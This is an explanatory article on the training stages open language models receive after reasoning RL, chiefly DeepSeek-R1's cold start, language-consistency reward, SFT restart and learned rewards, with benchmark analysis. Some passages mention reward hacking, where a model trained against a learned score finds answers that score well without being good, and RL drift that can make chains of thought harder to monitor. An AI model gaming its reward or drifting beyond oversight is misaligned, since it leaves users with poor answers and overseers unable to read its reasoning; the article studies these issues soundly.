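# Alignment stages added after reasoning RL in open language models

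## What reasoning RL leaves undone, and the stages that follow it

Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. For some years its main purpose was to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, much of the effort has gone into reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem in mathematics, code or logic, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This reasoning RL produces strong problem-solvers, but it doesn't reward answers for being readable, courteous or safe. The companies that publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, therefore add further training stages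 before and after it.

### From base model to assistant

A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base and trained to answer questions, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stops.

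OpenAI set the standard recipe for this change with InstructGPT in 2022: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then RL against that reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example prompts with good responses in a fixed conversation format. The loss usually covers only the response. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, mostly written by other models. Developers often produce such examples by rejection sampling, in which they generate several responses per prompt and keep those that pass a check. SFT gives the model responses to copy, but no information about which of two responses is better or what to avoid.

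A reward model is a copy of the language model that the developer trains to give each response a single score *r*. The training data are comparisons in which people, or another language model, choose between two responses to the same prompt. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. In the RL step, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving the assistant far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for quality, and a model that trains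 against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It takes the same pairs, a chosen response *y*c and a rejected one *y*r, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

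Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one. DPO takes little compute because the model doesn't generate anything during training. Lambert notes that, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. This may make responses that nobody rated more likely.

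### One number for a whole answer

Reasoning RL replaces the learned score with a programmed check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the purest case, R1-Zero, an experimental model made by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran tests on code. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

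The order of training changed along with the reward. In the InstructGPT recipe, the model learned the task through SFT and was refined with RL, after which it was ready for users. DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human-written solutions, which often omit checking and second thoughts, would limit what the model could discover. The model now learned mostly through RL, and it was not yet ready for users when that stage ended.

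The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers (16 for R1-Zero), and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model.

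If four answers to one question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The first answer might be a tidy derivation in English, while the fourth reaches the same number but switches between English and Chinese and never defines its symbols. Both get +1, so training reinforces them equally. The two wrong answers are also treated the same, even if one is a clear explanation with a slip in the last line and the other is gibberish. If all four answers were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so the numerator of every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, however badly the answers were written.

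The formula can favor clear answers if the reward does. If the developer adds half a point for a correct answer that is also readable, the rewards become 1.5, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages about +1.35, −0.96, −0.96 and +0.58, so the clear answer now gains more than twice as much as the muddled one. But the half point is hard to award. A program can count the words in the wrong language, but judging tact or usefulness requires a learned reward model. DeepSeek kept such models out of its reasoning rewards because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale RL.

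On-policy distillation is another way to avoid relying on a single number. The student model generates an answer, a teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, and training moves the student towards the teacher token by token. Because the student generates the text, training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which SFT on the teacher's writing does not do. The two models usually need the same tokenizer.

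### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence about these stages comes from IFEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and they measure rather different things.

IFEval needs no judge because a program can verify whether a response follows the instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents around 500 prompts that use 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or including a keyword at least three times. A response of 401 words meets the first of these instructions even if it is dull or false. Results can be counted by prompt or by instruction, under a strict or a loose check, which gives four scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports the strict score for whole prompts, so IFEval figures from different reports may not be comparable.

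AlpacaEval measures a judge model's preferences. For each of 805 instructions, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Answer length strongly influences the judge. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by construction, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing only the prompt, without any training, shifts this score considerably. The win rate fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

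Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some of the bias remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's corrected score from 23% to 29% by varying the requested length. This matters for alignment stages because preference training makes answers longer. Lambert attributes this to average raters, who often take longer answers to be more thorough. When Dubois and colleagues applied the correction, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones trained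 with RLHF.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500 demanding ones, most of them technical. The judge writes its own solution, then rates the tested model's answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It repeats the rating with the two answers in reverse order. Version 2.0 has 500 hard queries and another 250 for creative writing, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

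An Arena-Hard score also means little unless the judge is known. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' answers to the 500 hard prompts fixed and varied only the judging. Rerunning GPT-4.1 as the judge with nothing else changed altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total by only about a point. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash altered 38.3% of outcomes and barely moved the total, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered 35.0% and lowered the total by four points. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel in the total, so Arena-Hard can rank two models fairly consistently even though its judgment of any single answer is unreliable.

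On other judged tests, rankings can change with the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges split between three different models for first place on the MT-Bench benchmark, and a Qwen model tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the panel's overall ranking. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the bias towards wordy answers differs between families of judges, so a correction that works for one family may fail for another.

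DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's judging prompt to build the preference pairs for R1's helpfulness reward model. It matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, which guards against a bias toward longer answers, but some of R1's later gain on Arena-Hard may still come from training on the benchmark's own judging criteria.

### Undoing damage, teaching, and changing the format

When a stage after reasoning RL raises a score, it may have undone damage the RL caused, taught the model something it never knew, or changed the format of its answers without changing their substance. Telling these apart requires earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), because the final score looks the same in each case.

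Damage shows in a comparison of the checkpoints just before and just after reasoning RL. If a score drops there and a later stage brings it back, the later stage has repaired something. DeepSeek published such a pair for R1:

| Benchmark | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 50.1 | 55.8 |
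| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Mathematics improved greatly, instruction following stayed flat, and the two judged benchmarks moved in opposite directions, which is thin evidence of damage. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless describes a trade-off in reasoning models between solving problems and following instructions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found a small loss when it tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after RL for reasoning with tools, with IFEval falling from 62.4 to 59.8. Lambert reports a standard deviation of 0.88 points on IFEval between repeated runs of the same model, so a drop of 2.6 is about twice what chance typically produces between two single runs. The larger harm in that experiment was a sharp rise in tool hallucination, in which a model calls tools that it does not have or that do not fit the task. The standard test of tool use improved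 at the same time, so a developer who watched only the usual benchmarks would have missed the problem.

If a model never had an ability, its score is low both before and after reasoning RL, and becomes high only after the later stage. R1-Zero is the clearest case, because its RL started from a base model, which had no assistant behavior to lose. Some abilities are still missing after the developers' later stages. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and other open models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use or how long it should be, and fewer than 25% of the reasoning texts met them. It seems more likely that the models never had this ability than that they lost it, because assistant training has traditionally graded the answer and not the reasoning, but confirming this would require earlier checkpoints.

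Whether a later stage changed only the format can be tested by comparing the checkpoints before and after it. Scores that depend only on a correct final answer should stay flat while judged scores rise. The earlier checkpoint can also be prompted to use the new style. If that alone recovers most of the rise, the stage has made a habit of something the model could already do. In the concise and verbose runs on AlpacaEval, one sentence in the prompt made a difference of more than 40 points, which suggests how large such an effect can be. A better format may still be worth having, especially for readers of a long chain of thought (the reasoning text before the final answer), but it is easier to achieve than a gain in ability.

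### Where the alignment stage can sit

Developers of open models disagree about whether alignment must come after reasoning RL. The argument for putting it there is that reasoning RL may make an assistant's conversational behavior worse. Their pipelines fall into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Order of training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment last | Reasoning RL, then general SFT and a final RL stage with preference rewards | DeepSeek-R1 |
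| Alignment first | RLHF, then reasoning RL | Nemotron-Cascade |
| Alignment mixed in | One main RL run with checkable and preference rewards together | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Alignment by distillation | Separate specialist models, then on-policy distillation into one student | MiMo-V2-Flash |

Putting alignment before reasoning RL is the most direct test of the damage theory, because if good behaviour survives the RL, a separate repair stage has little to repair. Mixing the rewards means the model never trains on correctness alone, but Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* observes that when developers combine mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run, the abilities eventually trade off against one another. That conflict is one reason developers turned to distillation in 2026. Xiaomi trained about six specialists for MiMo-V2-Flash so that none had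 to serve every goal at once. The categories can overlap, as in GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which runs reasoning RL, agent RL and general RL in turn and then distils.

The cold start, a small round of SFT on long reasoning examples, fits awkwardly into this scheme because it comes before reasoning RL and so can't repair flaws left by RL in the same run. DeepSeek introduced it because of flaws in an earlier model, R1-Zero, which was trained by RL alone and produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. The company went back to the same base model, collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, and trained on those before starting RL again.

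## How DeepSeek-R1 made its reasoning readable

### The trouble with R1-Zero's text

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. The model's summary, the part of the response meant for the user, also gave only the final answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* traces the language mixing to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. The reward did not discourage it. The reasoning also grew longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and "wait" was rare until about step 8,000 of 10,400. This rechecking probably helps the model catch errors, but it also gives readers more abandoned lines of reasoning to follow.

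DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's language mixing as occasional, and ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports little or no incoherence on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's benchmark of abstract puzzles. R1-Zero scored 14% using an average of 11,000 tokens, while R1 scored 15.8% using 6,000. ARC Prize concluded that a model can reason accurately and legibly without SFT where answers are easy to check. This conclusion rests on the testers' impression of one kind of task, and they noted that other users had confirmed the problems DeepSeek reported.

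### Rewriting R1-Zero's solutions

R1's cold start kept the substance of R1-Zero's solutions but changed the wording. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, using a sampling temperature of 1.0, which was high enough to make the solutions differ. DeepSeek discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or an unreadable format. It compared mathematical answers using the algebra library SymPy, so equivalent expressions counted as correct. Other rules filtered out repetition and mixed languages.

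Human annotators converted reasoning from R1-Zero into a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put their versions into a prompt as examples, and a language model rewrote further solutions in the same style. DeepSeek then had its general assistant, DeepSeek-V3, refine the reasoning and summaries, and instructed it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. People then checked all the machine-written text. DeepSeek wanted first-person reasoning that starts by working out what the problem requires, proceeds in detail, and includes reflection and verification.

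Because R1-Zero's summaries contained only an answer, V3 had to write new ones from the reasoning. Its instructions were to show the key steps, stay faithful to the original, add no steps or conclusions, and not attempt the problem itself. These limits were sensible because V3 could easily have introduced mistakes of its own. It scores 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score.

DeepSeek collected 5,151 coding problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The original test cases weren't public, so an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then chose tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote short answers based on examples, to keep the output concise.

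DeepSeek calls its motive primarily product-driven. It believes users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes what appears to be an earlier version of the report, in which DeepSeek also aimed to see whether a little high-quality data could improve the reasoning or speed up the training.

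DeepSeek also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much. It says the vivid, human-sounding reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason for caution. It measured how much each step of a chain of thought changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer, then trained another model to predict this from the text. Training improved the predictions considerably for incorrect responses, but predictions for correct ones remained far from the best possible score. A reader who finds R1's reasoning easy to follow may still be wrong about which steps produced the answer.

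### A reward for staying in one language

SFT gave the model a habit of writing in one language, but the RL that followed could wear the habit away. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward to the reasoning RL:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

Suppose the question is in English and the chain of thought has 400 words, 40 of them Chinese. The language consistency reward is then 360/400, or 0.9, and DeepSeek adds it directly to the other rewards. If every answer earns the format reward, we can ignore that reward when comparing totals. A correct answer with this reasoning then gets 1.9, compared with 2.0 if the reasoning is entirely in English. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English gets 1.0, the same as a correct answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese, so a wrong answer can at most tie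 with a correct one.

The language reward pushes the model hardest to stay in one language on questions it already gets right every time, because GRPO compares answers to the same question. When two of four answers are correct and the rewards are 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9, the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so they depend mostly on correctness. If all four answers are correct and the rewards are 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9, the advantages become +1, −1, +1 and −1. Without the language reward, these advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so here a difference of 0.1 in reward affects training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer normally would.

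The reward measures only the share of words in the target language, so circular reasoning full of undefined symbols scores 1.0 if all the words are English. R1 therefore depended on the cold start for every other aspect of readability.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that had the same cold-start data. Without the reward, consistency gradually deteriorated during RL, so examples in a single language were not enough to keep this model consistent. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer the more readable output.

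In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave the full-size R1-Zero and R1 the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark in Chinese and in English. Neither model switched languages on the English versions. On the Chinese ones, R1-Zero switched in 10.9% of problems and R1 in 27.1%, although DeepSeek's account would suggest that R1 switches less. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for long reasoning because it causes repetition and unstable results.

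The conflict may be smaller than the switch counts suggest. Text in the wrong language made up 0.82% of R1-Zero's tokens and 0.38% of R1's. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the target language, not the number of switches, so a model loses very little reward for using many brief foreign phrases.

### Reading the first three checkpoints

DeepSeek calls the checkpoints before and after R1's reasoning RL Dev1 and Dev2. Their scores can be set beside R1-Zero's.

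| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

DeepSeek trained Dev1 from V3-Base, so the first two columns don't show one model before and after SFT. Dev1 learned from R1-Zero only through a few thousand rewritten solutions. It scored 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME because those solutions didn't pass on everything R1-Zero could do. DeepSeek attributes this to the small size of the dataset. Reasoning RL then recovered 15 of those points.

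Dev2 still trails R1-Zero by 14 points on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and by five on GPQA Diamond. The earlier version of the report said that cold-start data gave better performance than R1-Zero, which is true here for code but not for mathematics. The scores don't show that a human style of reasoning makes a model perform worse, because R1-Zero had much more training. Its training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for all of R1's stages together, and for the last 2,200 steps the model could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, twice the limit in R1's reasoning RL.

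The 25-point rise on IFEval is surprising because the cold-start data that DeepSeek describes consists of reasoning problems, not instructions about length or keywords. The summaries may explain part of the gain, since a bare final answer can't run to 400 words or use a keyword three times. Scores also jumped on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where the judge was given only the final summary and not the reasoning. A model that had learned to write a proper summary would do better on all three benchmarks without having become any more capable. Having V3 write summaries for R1-Zero's answers, and scoring those, would show how much of the gain came from this.

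The answers show little sign of damage from reasoning RL, the only stage between Dev1 and Dev2. Arena-Hard was the only score in the table to fall. It lost 3.8 points, and a score near 75% on 500 prompts has a sampling error of roughly two points. DeepSeek judged that this stage had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference, which seems right. Dev2 mostly needed later stages to improve it in ways earlier stages had not, rather than to repair damage from RL.

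The two judged benchmarks leave out the chain of thought. The first repair to its readability was incomplete: when DeepSeek sampled from Dev2 to build data for the next stage, it found the output sometimes chaotic and hard to read, and again had to filter out mixed languages and long paragraphs. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) provides similar evidence from a more controlled setting. With GPT-OSS 20B judging legibility, training for correctness alone gave the least legible reasoning of the methods compared, a small drop of 2.1 points from the original model.

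### Why RL lets the wording drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain how this can happen. In their setting the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If *x* is the question, *z* a chain of thought and *y* the answer, the model's chance of giving that answer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The expected reward depends only on how often the model reaches the right answer. Training can therefore shift probability from readable chains to unreadable ones without lowering the reward, as long as the unreadable ones lead to the right answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller measure this drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They prove that RL of this kind sets no upper limit on drift, while SFT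 does, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of examples.

On this account, R1's cold start limited the drift, and the RL that followed removed that limit. GRPO penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without capping the total.

Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift, which has been proved possible, actually occurs. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using SFT and RL separately, with five random seeds each. They then had other small models guess the final answer from part of each chain of thought, without seeing the question. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after SFT, while Qwen's showed almost no difference. Before any training, Qwen could already solve about 61%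 of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift comes with the discovery of new behavior, so a model that only has to draw on existing abilities should drift little. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from one easy dataset and three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits reward, and conclude that keeping reasoning monitorable may reduce performance. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer counts as having drifted even if its chain of thought hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its words must have changed meaning. They have not yet tested the result in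 an experiment.

### Whether mixing languages helps

Li and colleagues think that reasoning that mixes languages is often better, which would mean the language reward suppresses something useful. They examined checkpoints saved during a small model's RL training and found that mixing increased as training progressed. Within a group of answers to the same question, the mixed ones also did better on average, so GRPO reinforced mixing.

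Li and colleagues' main experiment used Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched language in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of MATH500. When they blocked every English word during generation but left mathematical notation alone, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same block raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. They attribute the gain to the model handling Gaokao questions better in Chinese but still tending to switch to English.

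Many of the switches were small, such as "Cauchy" or "polynomial long division" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and a ban on English forces the model to find other wording. Li and colleagues accept that such a rigid constraint may itself lower accuracy. A milder penalty such as DeepSeek's would probably lower it by less than the 5.6 points lost under the ban, and in DeepSeek's test on the 7B model, mathematics performance hardly fell. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which switches would help and used it to steer the model. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five splits of the data.

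Other evidence weakly favors mixing languages. *x1* (2026) trained a model to choose its thinking language. On a multilingual version of AIME, answers that became more mixed showed a net gain of 0.85%, while those that became less mixed gained 0.11%. On an easier benchmark, the gains were 0.26% and 0.21%. These effects are tiny and only correlational. Li and colleagues mention a contrary result from Xie and colleagues, who found that mixing harmed a smaller model's performance on logic puzzles.

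*Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) deliberately mixed languages by having a teacher model reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms from the question in Korean. Student models trained on this reasoning usually did better than those trained on reasoning in one language, and reasoning only in Korean was clearly less accurate. A Korean reader who knows English could easily follow the mixed text, but a reward based on the share of words in the target language would score it lower. The benefit seems to come from reasoning in the model's stronger language while keeping the question's exact terms, rather than from mixing languages in general.

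DeepSeek's reward therefore seems to make reasoning readable with little downside, at least for questions in Chinese and English. It works less well for other languages. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may reason and even respond in English when asked a question in one of them.

### Readable reasoning without a human style

Whether R1 is easier to read than R1-Zero depends partly on what counts as readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a problem when given the opening portion of a chain of thought. R1 ranked third of twelve models on this test, but eleventh for brevity and eighth for avoiding repetition. Its reasoning therefore contains what a weaker model needs, but spread over a lot of text. R1-Zero wasn't among the twelve, so the study can't show how much of R1's high rank is due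 to the cold start.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) test the need for a human style more directly in *Ring-Zero*. They applied RL to a trillion-parameter base model without using any reasoning examples written or annotated by people. They report that plain RL made the text hard to read, as it had for DeepSeek, and repetitive. Their fix resembles DeepSeek's cold start, but without human involvement. After a first round of RL, they sampled several solutions per question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model cut whatever it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the results and ran more RL.

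Their AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 89.1% after the first round of RL to 92.3% after they went back to the base model and fine-tuned it, whereas DeepSeek's had fallen from 77.9% to 59.0%. The comparison is loose because the two projects differ in model size and in the amount and kind of data, but it suggests that Dev1's losses were not an inevitable result of making the text readable.

To measure readability, Tang and colleagues had a language model compare chains of thought on 90 AIME problems. It chose Ring-Zero's over those of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B by wide margins. On problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero's reasoning averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others'. The judge was a language model and all the problems were mathematical, so human readers with open-ended questions might judge the reasoning differently. Scale also seems to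 matter, because a smaller version with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its reasoning and check its answers.

The large model developed numbered steps and headings without such a reward. Its text also included remarks that it might be having a "brain fart", that it would "wing it" on one answer, and that one of its own ideas was genius. Tang and colleagues attribute this to forum discussions in the pretraining data. The human tone that DeepSeek warned about can evidently appear even when a model isn't trained to sound human.

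## How DeepSeek-R1 restored general helpfulness and safety

After pretraining, Dev2 had been trained only on problems with checkable answers, and none of its rewards had addressed safety. DeepSeek added two more stages to make it a general assistant. A large round of SFT that mixed reasoning with everyday tasks produced a checkpoint called Dev3. A second round of RL, with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, then turned Dev3 into R1.

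### Eight hundred thousand examples

About 600,000 of the SFT examples came from Dev2 through rejection sampling. The model answered each reasoning problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The earlier RL had used only problems that a rule could grade. For the SFT data, DeepSeek also included problems that no rule could grade reliably and used DeepSeek-V3, its general assistant, to grade them. V3 received the question, a reference answer and Dev2's answer, then wrote an analysis and judged the answer correct or incorrect. To pass, an answer had to match the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. DeepSeek also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

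The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data for these. For some tasks it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, but not for greetings such as "hello". DeepSeek wanted V3 to reason in short, conversational paragraphs without markdown, and to begin by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. Human annotators then checked the output for accuracy.

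In one published example, a user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The reasoning before the poem covers the twist that the line calls for, the choice of an underwater setting, possible rhyme schemes and a plan for two stanzas. R1 therefore first learned to plan poems by imitating V3, which is not a reasoning model, and the habit owes little to the RL on mathematics. DeepSeek found that these artificial traces made the model more precise about what a request demanded, because they make constraints on format and structure explicit. That may explain part of the IFEval gain at this stage.

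The table gives DeepSeek's counts and average lengths, with the shares worked out from them.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

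Lambert describes the mixture as roughly three-quarters reasoning and one-quarter general queries, which is correct by number of examples. But the general examples are much shorter and make up only 6% of the tokens. If the loss counted every token equally, as is common in SFT, they had far less influence on the model than you would expect from their number. Nearly all the examples are a single question and answer, which DeepSeek warns may limit R1 in longer conversations.

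### Starting again from the base model

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples instead of training Dev2 further. The training details in *DeepSeek-R1* state that both rounds of SFT started from this base model and made two to three passes through the data. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), repeats this, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of the model's reasoning, also describes restarting from the base model. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the SFT as continuing from the RL checkpoint, and Lambert's summary is unclear about the starting point.

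Dev3 inherited none of Dev2's weights, so anything reasoning RL had taught Dev2, and any harm it had done, could reach Dev3 only through text that Dev2 wrote and the filters let through. If RL had made Dev2 curt in conversation, for example, restarting from the base model would have discarded that fault rather than repaired it, because the general examples came from elsewhere. A better score for Dev3 is therefore evidence of how well the base model learned from the new data, but it is little evidence of whether SFT can repair a model that RL has damaged.

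Restarting could also have lost reasoning ability. This had happened on a small scale in the cold start, when training on a few thousand rewritten solutions left Dev1 almost 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME. Dev3's weights had never undergone RL, but after training on 600,000 of Dev2's solutions it scored 78.1% on AIME, against Dev2's 74.0%. On a test of 30 problems, that difference is little more than one problem, too small to show that Dev3 was better than Dev2. But the restart clearly didn't lose much reasoning ability, which supports DeepSeek's view that Dev1 did poorly because its dataset was small.

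DeepSeek also trained other companies' models on the same 800,000 examples. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME after this SFT alone. When DeepSeek instead applied more than 10,000 steps of RL directly to that base model, it reached 47.0%. At least for a model of this size, training on a stronger model's solutions worked much better than direct RL.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, explains the purpose of a similar restart. Its developers think RL is good for sharpening reasoning but takes a lot of compute to extend it. They sampled four solutions per question from their RL model, kept those that passed the RL reward, and favored questions on which the solutions agreed. They then retrained from the clean pretraining checkpoint on this data and began a second round of RL from the result. DeepSeek's compute use fits this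 reasoning, since creating the SFT data took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. Showing whether the restart was better than simply continuing from Dev2 would require a parallel run that did the latter.

### Two learned rewards

In the second RL stage, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic problems. It used reward models for everything else, although it had not used them in the first RL stage.

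The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that didn't require long reasoning. V3 judged the pairs, so R1 learned to satisfy V3's estimate of what people want. DeepSeek instructed V3, in Arena-Hard's format, to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the two responses, and then weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they were. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized because judges can favor whichever comes first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

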